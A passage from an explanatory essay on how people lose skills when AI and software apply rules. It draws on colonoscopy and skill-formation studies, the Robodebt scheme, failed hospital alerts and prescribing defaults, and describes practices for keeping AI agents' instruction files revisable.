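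The two-point line is more worrying than AccComp's software in two ways. The software stayed correct because its maker kept up with tax law, so the accountants' ignorance did little visible harm until managers took the software away. No outside company updates the research team's context file, and the people who are supposed to maintain its rule for judging training runs have stopped judging runs themselves. Outsiders also caught AccComp's mistakes, because a tax office and clients compared figures that had to agree, but nobody outside the research team will complain about an improvement that its agents discarded.

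### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

Medical researchers have tried to measure deskilling directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

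Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for detecting polyps in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the drop, it reduced experienced doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth within a few months.

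Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for doubt. The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. The examination date was supposed to determine who got AI, but it isn't clear that it did so for all the later patients who went without. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find, and they had too few examinations to analyze each doctor separately. Two other measures, the average number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced ones, didn't fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

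Some of these objections are weaker than they look. By Zhou's figures, the later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas found. The drop also remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, age and other factors. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though this could be due to chance. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, but those tend to be larger and easier to see. The doubt about how patients ended up without AI is more serious. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, detection without it would fall even if nobody had lost any skill.

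A longer study offers evidence against a loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI in half of its examination units. They compared 2,356 examinations done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced got better at it, even in examinations without AI. Weaker doctors showed no significant change in unaided examinations. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single center, that none of the doctors were beginners, and that the study team included developers of the software.

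Both results may be right, since the studies involved different centers, doctors and software. They probably understate the risk for the invented team, whose researchers have stopped judging results altogether. Colonoscopists at all these centers still did some examinations without AI, much like the scheduled unassisted practice that people propose as a remedy. Neither study covers doctors who learn the job with AI from the start.

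### What should count as a loss of skill?

Neither study shows what the doctors would have done without any exposure to AI. Okumura's good detectors might have improved even more, and Budzyń's doctors might have found fewer adenomas that winter anyway. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a measure that makes this comparison explicit. They call it the skilling effect:

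λₜ = average of [Yₜ(assisted until t, then unassisted) − Yₜ(never assisted)]

Here Yₜ is how well a decision turns out at time t. The formula compares the results of people who lose AI help at time t, after having it until then, with the results they would have had at that time if they had never had help. A negative value means deskilling, and a positive value means that people learned something from using the AI.

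Wang and Baiocchi also define a habituation effect, which compares people who have had help all along with people who are getting it for the first time. Suppose doctors without AI get 70% of cases right throughout a year. A doctor who starts using AI gets 80% right at first but only 74% after a year, because they have begun to accept its suggestions without looking closely. If the AI is then switched off, the doctor gets 65%. The habituation effect is −6 points (74 minus 80), and the skilling effect is −5 (65 minus 70). A hospital that compared only year-end results with and without AI would see a four-point benefit and might be satisfied. Habituation matters for wrong rules because people can stop checking while they still have the skill to notice a mistake.

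Nobody can observe the same doctor both with and without a year of AI. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest randomly assigning people to different schedules, where some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Researchers can then compare people who have just lost the AI with people who have never had it.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure. One common design randomly assigns AI help case by case. But if using the AI changes how people work without it, the unaided cases don't show how people would have worked had they never used it. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for colonoscopy. A review of 44 trials found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Some of that difference could come from doctors getting worse at unaided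 examinations, though Zhou says nobody can tell without looking closely at how each trial worked.

### What happens when experimenters take the help away?

Several experiments do compare people who have lost AI help with people who never had it, usually after less than an hour of use.

In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022), 291 people each made 60 choices between a risky and a safe investment, using advice from four experts. Participants had to learn whom to trust, and this depended on the state of the economy, which they couldn't see while deciding. One expert was right 80% of the time in a good economy but half the time in a bad one. For another, it was the reverse. During the first 30 choices, about half the participants also saw a prediction from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time.

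People with the model made the better choice 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those without it. After the model was removed without warning, people who had used it made the better choice 61.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for those who never had it, a skilling effect of −3.2 points. The task was new to everyone, so the gap arose because people without the model had learned more, not because the others had forgotten a skill. People who had trusted the model blindly did worst after it was removed.

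This experiment is probably the closest to the two-point line, because participants had to learn when to believe a piece of evidence, and the answer changed with conditions. It also shows why the trade is tempting, since people who used the model for half of the 60 choices still did better overall. If the two gaps stayed the same, people would have to work without the model for about 3.6 times as long as they had worked with it before they lost out overall. But Bauer and colleagues point out that predictive models tend to fail when conditions change, and that is when an organization most needs people who can decide without them.

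In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers who were learning a Python library they had not used before. According to DevClass' *Anthropic research* (2026), 52 mainly junior software engineers completed two tasks with the library, Trio, and half of them had AI help. Anthropic, which sponsored the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about Trio, compared with 67% for the group that coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether people can tell that code is wrong and why. Of the abilities these experiments measured, debugging is the most similar to noticing a mistake in an agent's work.

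In other experiments, people seem to have lost the habit of trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 15 fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers, for help with the first 12. Nobody had help on the last three. People who had used the AI solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

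That comparison had a flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. AI users could meet that cutoff by copying answers, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

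The people without AI had just had more practice, and some AI users may have become less willing to make an effort. A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget how to do fractions. Participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the less motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for answers.

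Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a milder effect. They had 124 people solve puzzles in which clues determined the order of six objects. For 20 minutes in the middle, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI put one object in its place. Once the AI was gone, all the groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had given up the least per request took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had no AI help. All the groups had improved since the start, so the AI seems to have slowed learning without stopping it. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help also improved more, but how often they asked made no difference.

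Sometimes AI help leaves people better at working alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, mainly among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. In another trial, a GPT-4 tutor lowered high-school students' later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm. In *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), call-center workers with an AI assistant were still faster during outages than they had been before they got it, presumably because they had learned from its suggestions.

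Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding learning across the population. In these studies, people learned less when the AI did the thinking for them. Agents working from standing instructions usually do that, because they are meant to deliver finished work. A researcher who reads "gain under two points, reverted" sees the decision but has no reason to look at the scores or wonder what produced them.

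### Which part of a skill goes first?

Pilots have worked with automation for decades. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their thinking more. Pilots had more trouble keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

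Noticing a bad rule requires that kind of thinking. If the same pattern holds for the invented team, its researchers could still train a model and compare two scores if asked, but they might no longer notice that a year of failed ideas looks strange. A company that tested its staff only by having them do the old job by hand would miss this loss.

People's impressions of their own skills aren't a good substitute for testing what they can still do without AI. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, reports that AI tools were making staff more productive but that staff worried about losing skills. AccComp's accountants had no such worries, even though they had lost a good deal of skill. The engineers' worry may even help them,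 if it makes them look at the code more often.

### Would more practice have exposed the two-point line?

These studies mostly measured whether people could do a task, such as finding adenomas or solving fraction problems. They didn't test whether people notice that a method has gone wrong. In several of them, the machine was rarely wrong. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the answers, the AI in the logic puzzles was always correct, and AccComp's software did everything right.

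A better test would keep Wang and Baiocchi's comparison but measure a different outcome. Some researchers would read agents' summaries for several months while others judged results themselves. The experimenters would then show both groups a log full of rejected one-point gains and ask whether anything looked wrong. Researchers with a feel for the scores should catch this kind of mistake, but the practiced group might miss it too, because people who apply the same threshold every day can stop questioning it, as the staff at Moody's did with their assumptions.

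Not every lost skill matters. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand as skills that technology has made obsolete. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A researcher who can no longer write a training program from memory may be just as good at judging evidence. Even a feel for how much scores vary may be unnecessary if the team's software regularly repeats the unchanged recipe and prints the standard deviation next to the threshold. But somebody has to know to ask for the standard deviation, and to understand what a drop from 0.7 to 0.2 means for the threshold.

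The team also needs only one person to notice. Suppose a researcher who still judges results has a 10% chance each month of realizing that the bar is too high, and one who only reads summaries has a 1% chance. If all six researchers judge results, somebody will almost certainly notice within a year. If all six only read summaries, the chance is a little over half. If one judges results and the other five never notice anything, it is about 72%. Keeping one person in practice could therefore do more good than having six people read summaries, but that person may leave, as AccComp's key user did.

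Writing the instructions may preserve some of the skill. Ruissalo's accountants became better at explaining their work while helping to correct the invoice system, and AccComp's accountants wrote manuals as part of relearning their work. An employee who receives a finished skill file from an administrator gets no such practice. New recruits are in the weakest position because they have never done the work by hand and had no part in deciding the rules.

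## How do institutions find and fix a wrong rule once software applies it?

Suppose one of the six researchers does look through the log and suspects that the two-point threshold is too high. The agents will keep reverting one-point gains, because noticing an error is only the first of four steps in correcting it. Someone also has to diagnose the problem by working out that scores vary much less than they did a year ago. The team then has to decide to lower the threshold, and the administrator who spread it to other groups may object. Finally, someone has to make sure every agent in every group uses the new threshold.

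Benefit agencies and hospitals used software to apply their rules long before they had AI agents, and some of those rules were wrong. Inquiries and medical researchers have reconstructed how people found and fixed them.

In the 1970s, the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described two ways of responding to an error. In single-loop learning, people correct the action but keep the rule behind it. In double-loop learning, they also question the rule. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68 degrees but cannot evaluate whether 68 is a sensible setting.

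If an agent breaks a rule by keeping a change that gained 1.4 points, and a researcher reverts the change, that is single-loop learning. This is usually the right response, because many errors are lapses in applying a sound rule. But when the rule itself is wrong, each such correction makes the work follow it more closely.

### Australia's averaging rule

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how the scheme came about and why it lasted. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview in full.

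For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings that people on benefits reported to it with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. Staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a high likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed payment records. Officers averaged someone's income over a period only in limited circumstances, often with that person's agreement.

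Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the person could explain it. The software sent people a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, it divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated their benefits. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people during the main online phase.

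The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and claims no benefits while working. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives benefits. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her pay is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

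Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$50. The software would therefore claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty of A$585, even though she owes nothing.

The employer's figure and the woman's reports are both right in this example. The error comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed the method for the inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. They are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

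Robodebt's rule was wrong for this purpose from the start, so it wasn't an outdated instruction. Averaging had been tolerable when an officer used it occasionally as an estimate and could also check payslips. The designers kept the estimate and removed the checks. The administrator in the invented example makes a similar mistake by giving the two-point line to groups that use different tests.

### Who notices?

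Officials noticed the problem with Robodebt before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that David Mason, an acting director at the Department of Social Services, called the method "flawed" in November 2014 because, under the law, income is assessed by the fortnight. His department's lawyers raised the same concern.

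In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, protested that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later, according to The Canberra Times, she wrote to tell the head of her department that others were misleading her about the scheme. Taylor had worked under both the old process and the new one, so she could compare them in a way that a newer recruit could not.

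The software also made the error easy to see. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files officers had reviewed in a year. By December, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. If a few officers had made the same mistake now and then, the complaints would have been scattered and might have looked like isolated blunders.

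Errors in hospital software can be much harder to notice. Many hospitals' electronic records show doctors an alert when a patient's data meet certain conditions. In 2016, Adam Wright and colleagues described several of these alerts failing at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can affect the thyroid. It stopped working after the drug's identifying code changed in another system. A reminder to test young children for lead stopped after somebody accidentally edited its rule.

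A doctor who sees no reminder will normally assume that the patient doesn't need the test. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal article on these systems, quotes Wright's team as concluding that malfunctions are "widespread". The team also judged that hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback weren't good enough to catch malfunctions before they reached users.

Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine more cases from various healthcare organizations. Some alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and others failed to appear when they should. A common cause was a list of medication routes that included some that don't carry a drug to the whole body, so an alert meant for tablets might also appear for a skin cream.

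Doctors notice needless alerts. A clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said of one, "The sepsis flag I often disagree with". But when an alert fails to appear, doctors see nothing to disagree with. An alert can also go wrong without anyone editing it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in medical recommendations, working practices, software and hospital policy as possible causes.

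Even in welfare, some errors stay hidden for longer. Australia's benefits agency also used a method called income apportionment when it didn't know exactly when someone had earned their pay. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* reports that it applied the method where the law didn't allow it. The law changed in December 2020. The agencies told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, about the problem in February 2023, according to Anderson's *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*. Concerns had arisen because a tribunal sent some debts back for recalculation.

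How soon people notice a wrong rule therefore depends a good deal on whom it hurts and whether they can tell. People who received Robodebt bills could see mistakes in them because they knew what they had earned. The two-point line is more like the missing thyroid reminder, because discarding an improvement gives no one a similar sign that something is wrong.

### Finding the cause

You might expect thousands of copies of the same mistake to be easy to diagnose. Research on airlines suggests that it isn't so simple. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes were with the formula

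diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with three mechanical causes scores 0. One with two mechanical causes and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose accidents and incidents over the previous three years had more varied causes later had fewer of them. The average rate was about four per 100,000 departures. The rate was about 0.9 lower when the variety of causes within each event was one standard deviation higher, and about 1.7 lower when the variety across an airline's events was one standard deviation higher. The study controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its earlier events.

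Their explanation is that people are tempted to blame the pilot after a simple accident and stop there, while a varied record of accidents leads them to look deeper. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In the first, the pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, the engines lost their oil in flight because mechanics had forgotten to replace the covers. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realized that its emphasis on punctual departures had made both the pilot and the mechanics rush. Questioning that emphasis was double-loop learning, whereas retraining the pilot would have been single-loop learning.

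Software that applies one wrong rule produces very little of this variety. But Haunschild and Sullivan also found that, when accidents had a single cause, airlines that had experienced more of one type later had fewer of that type. So an organization can learn from repetition, at least if it recognizes the repeated events as the same problem, which official investigators help airlines do. The largest airlines didn't benefit from variety in their own accidents and seemed to learn from the industry's experience instead.

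At Human Services, the variety of faults in the online system may have distracted the department from the averaging rule. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names, and occasionally went down altogether. The department could work on all of these faults without changing the rule. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems recipients had experienced, and later restarted it with averaging still in place.

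Software should make it easier to find where a rule fails, because a programmed rule is exact and anyone who can read it can try it on a case like the woman's A$26,000. You can't test an officer's habits that way. But the debt notices didn't explain how the software had calculated its figures, so the people with the best evidence that their debts were wrong couldn't see the rule that had produced them. A context file is much easier to read, provided that whoever notices the problem has access to it.

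### Deciding to change the rule

With Robodebt, people had noticed and diagnosed the error years before the government decided to act.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Officials and lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging doesn't fit the law | In March 2015 a cabinet committee approves a proposal that doesn't mention averaging |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor objects | The scheme goes nationwide in September |
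| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press and welfare groups report wrong debts | Human Services pauses the scheme, then resumes it after the Ombudsman finds that its rules reflect the law |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says the method isn't permissible | Nobody has the draft finalized or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income can't prove a debt by itself | On November 19 the minister announces that the government will stop relying on it alone |

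The fix came five years after the first legal advice, a little over three years after the nationwide launch, and about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice.

Meanwhile, some people took their debts to a tribunal, which set a number of them aside because averaging alone couldn't show what a person had earned. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In 2019, when a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the department recalculated it as nil in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on the method. Correcting individual debts without reconsidering the method is single-loop learning, although here the department was avoiding the larger question on purpose.

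Ministers and officials, rather than software, caused most of this delay, and the same conduct could keep a bad rule going on paper forms. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion, mostly through Robodebt, and ministers publicly attacked the scheme's critics. SBS reports that the inquiry found employees felt unable to raise risks because senior managers were intimidating. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to Macdonald, the second official had herself raised concerns two years earlier about averaging.

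Automation did make it harder to refuse a wrong rule or quietly work around it, though. An officer told to raise a false debt can look at the payslips and refuse, or quietly settle the case correctly. Taylor's refusal could not stop 20,000 notices a week, and nobody here played the part of the foremen at the old Fremont car plant, who quietly replaced bad job designs. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

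Automation also made the mistake more expensive to admit. The government had budgeted for savings that depended on having almost no officers involved, but a lawful process would have needed officers to get the missing payment records. Correcting the rule meant giving up those savings. A company that has cut staff because agents now do the work could face the same problem when someone finds that the agents' instructions are wrong.

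An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) says that people who ask for a review of some newer automated decisions in Australia can get only another automated assessment. If so, a reviewer who finds a faulty rule can't correct even the individual case, because the same rule will presumably give the same answer. Carney is somewhat more hopeful in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, arguing that reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

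### Putting the change into effect

Once an institution has made a decision, software can carry it out very quickly. The best evidence comes from defaults in prescribing software, the options that apply unless a doctor chooses something else.

Mitesh Patel and colleagues studied two attempts to get doctors to prescribe cheaper generic drugs instead of brand-name ones. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* summarizes the earlier one, from 2015. When doctors at some clinics searched for a brand name, the software listed only generic versions. Generic prescribing at these clinics rose 10.5 percentage points more than at other clinics for beta blockers and 4 points more for statins. A smaller rise for a third class of drugs could have been due to chance.

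Patel and colleagues reported on a simpler design in 2016. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed its software so that every prescription was for the generic version unless the doctor ticked a box. The share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98% almost immediately. Doctors already knew about generics, and the health system already wanted them to prescribe generics more often, so the only step left was to change the software.

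A central change can also reach people more evenly than advice does. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* examined a switch to a 90-day default supply of statins in November 2022. The share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid and people from poorer areas were less likely to get the longer supply. Of these gaps, only the one between Hispanic and white patients remained afterwards, and it narrowed from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points.

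Some defaults work less well. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, a randomized trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments, a default of ten tablets increased the share of prescriptions for ten or fewer by only 7.6 percentage points. Doctors can override a default if they think the patient needs more. AI agents override their instructions less often, which is probably why the one sentence Xu and Wu added changed their agents' choices so much.

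The same mechanism also spreads bad numbers. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency department that had a preset quantity for its most commonly prescribed opioid. The preset saved time, but it may have led staff to prescribe more than they thought necessary. Prescribing fell after the hospital removed the preset, though the study compares only the four months before with the four months after.

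A correction can take years when each professional has to change their own habits. In 2001, a Belgian trial found that keeping blood sugar within a narrow range saved lives in intensive care. A much larger international trial in 2009 found that it caused more deaths. Daniel Niven and colleagues examined American intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 and found that the practice had spread slowly after the first trial and hardly declined after the second. The evidence against it was in a leading journal, so the profession had noticed and diagnosed the error, but hundreds of separate units still had to act on it. Many of them managed insulin with written protocols, so the practice may have persisted partly because nobody revised those documents.

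Changing a rule quickly doesn't undo the harm it has already done. In May 2020, six months after it stopped relying on averaging, the Australian government announced it would refund the debts. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Refunds could not make up for the worst harm. The inquiry heard from a mother whose 22-year-old son had died by suicide after learning of a debt.

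The hypothetical research team can recover more easily if its agents have logged every change they reverted. It can then lower its threshold and retest the changes that gained between 0.6 and two points. Six researchers working by habit probably wouldn't have kept such a complete log.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

All of these systems used fixed rules, not language models. A language model processing the woman's file might well flag that she seemed to have worked for only half the year, and it might also recognize amiodarone under a new code. Agents should be better than older software at detecting such errors, but the experiments on outdated context files found that an agent may report a conflict and still follow the wrong rule. Agents are also less predictable than fixed rules. A programmer can run a fixed rule on one case and know how it will treat every identical case, but has to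 test an agent many times.

The way organizations work around the software carries over more directly to AI that follows written instructions. One text governs every case, and the people who used to handle the cases no longer see them. Someone may have come to depend on the savings. Editing that text changes all later work.

One imperfect example comes from Amazon, whose retail website had several outages within about a week in March 2026. After press reports blamed AI, Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed systems that let one team's mistake spread too far.

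Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting where managers were due to discuss the outages.

The tool happened to consult a wiki page, which isn't a standing instruction, and a person rather than an agent took the final action. Still, an engineer who had opened the old page might have seen its date or remembered that the team no longer worked that way. Advice from an AI tool can easily arrive without those clues. People noticed the problem quickly because it contributed to an outage. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance, but doesn't say how long the page had been wrong. Correcting that page would remove one error, but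 asking why the tool used outdated pages at all would be closer to double-loop learning, and Amazon may have done that too.

Software clearly speeds up the last step, but it is most likely to cause delay in noticing the error, at least when the error doesn't hurt anyone who can complain. The slowest step in Robodebt was the decision, but people were mainly to blame for that delay. None of this research compares how long the same wrong rule takes to go through all four steps when people apply it and when software does.

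Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the total time needed to notice and correct an outdated rule. Suppose that without a context file, the six researchers would have needed four months to realize that their two-point habit was out of date and another eight to get everyone to drop it. With the file, the edit takes a minute, so the correction comes sooner as long as somebody notices the problem within a year.

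## Which practices keep instructions open to revision?

An organization that wants to notice an outdated rule in time can write down what the rule depends on, have software check it, look for evidence against it, or keep people in practice at judging results. These practices all take effort, and the evidence that they work is much stronger for catching outdated facts than outdated judgments.

### An entry that includes its own refutation

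The cheapest change is to the instruction itself. The invented team's context file only says to treat a gain under two points as noise and revert the change. A fuller entry might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | Revert a change that gains less than twice the standard deviation of a difference between two scores. On the current test, that is two points. |
| Reason | Most smaller gains are luck, and good ideas currently gain about four points. |
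| Evidence | Repeated runs of the unchanged recipe, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. |
| Review | Whenever the test or the number of runs per score changes, and every three months in any case. |
| What would overturn it | Five new scores for the unchanged recipe with a standard deviation under 0.35, or five gains of one to two points in a row that are still at least half a point when rerun. |

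This mainly addresses the first link in the argument for lock-in, that an instruction outlives its reasons. It may also weaken the second link, because an agent that comes across one of the listed results now has an instruction for interpreting it. Xu and Wu's added sentence did something similar for conventions that agents could see in the code.

The limit of 0.35 is half the original standard deviation of 0.7. If the true standard deviation has fallen to 0.2, a sample of five scores will have a standard deviation below the limit about 98% of the time. If it is still 0.7, this will happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the team should measure again before it changes anything.

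Chakrabarti's experiment suggests that recording reasons in this form helps keep a file short, but it doesn't show how much sooner a team would correct an outdated judgment. The entry also takes up space in the agent's context. The team could move the evidence to a separate document, but the overturning result should probably stay next to the rule, since an agent may never open the other document.

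### Review dates and living guidelines

Medical bodies have long experience with review dates. *The updating of clinical practice guidelines* surveyed 36 institutions that produce guidelines. Of these, 31 had a formal procedure for updating guidelines, but only 19 had one for deciding when a guideline was out of date.

Some bodies now maintain "living" guidelines, which experts revise as new studies appear instead of waiting for a scheduled review. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes a pilot in which Johnston and colleagues monitored the research behind 20 guidelines for a year and changed recommendations in six of them. With a review every three years, some of the old recommendations could have stayed in place for another year or two. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* looked at a larger example, Australia's stroke guidelines, and found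 that both their writers and their users considered continual updating feasible and acceptable.

Checking guidelines for outdated recommendations also takes a lot of work. For the four Spanish guidelines whose recommendations aged unevenly, *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that a full search retrieved 39,136 references. Reviewers found 69 key references for the 113 recommendations they had sampled, and 25 of those recommendations potentially needed an update. Not every topic needs constant checking. *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?* reports that participants thought monthly searches were necessary for only 6% of the topic areas they assessed in the Australian guidelines. They chose six-monthly or yearly searches much more often.

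A program can read the review dates in an instruction file and act on them, which is an advantage over medical guidelines. If the program deletes an expired rule, the agent falls back on its own judgment, which would be fine for the two-point line but possibly disastrous for a rule against deleting customers' records. A milder option is to keep the rule in force but have every agent mention in its final reply that the rule is overdue for review. The medical studies don't show which option is better, because doctors can use their own judgment about an old guideline and agents mostly don't.

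### Software that repairs the documents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is OpenAI's detailed account of automated upkeep. A harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its instructions, tools and checks. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven had Codex write about a million lines of code for an internal product and wrote none of it by hand.

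The team began with one large AGENTS.md file, which turned into "a graveyard of stale rules". Agents couldn't tell which rules were still true, people stopped maintaining the file, and its form made it hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. Programs check that these documents are up to date, correctly structured and linked to one another. A "doc-gardening" agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

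The engineers also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code that agents had copied from elsewhere in the project. They couldn't keep up, so they wrote down principles and had background agents look for violations. A person can review most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

This is a good way to keep descriptions accurate, but it could make a wrong judgment last longer. When a written rule isn't effective enough, the team turns it into an automatic check. Lopopolo writes that human taste is "captured once, then enforced continuously on every line of code". An agent sometimes forgets a line in a context file, but a check applies it every time. If the invented team had turned its two-point line into a script that reverts small gains, no agent would have a decision to question. The doc-gardening agent wouldn't help, because the code would match the document.

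In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026), a software engineer at the consulting firm Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code, and finds no account of how the team verified that the product worked as intended. The set-up took five months to build and involved far more work than maintaining a few text files. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how such a project will hold together over several years.

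Skill files can also go wrong when the outside services, software versions or web addresses they mention change, even if nobody in the organization changes anything. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor for this problem. SkillGuard lists the outside facts that a skill file mentions, then checks only those the procedure relies on. For example, it checks a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment.

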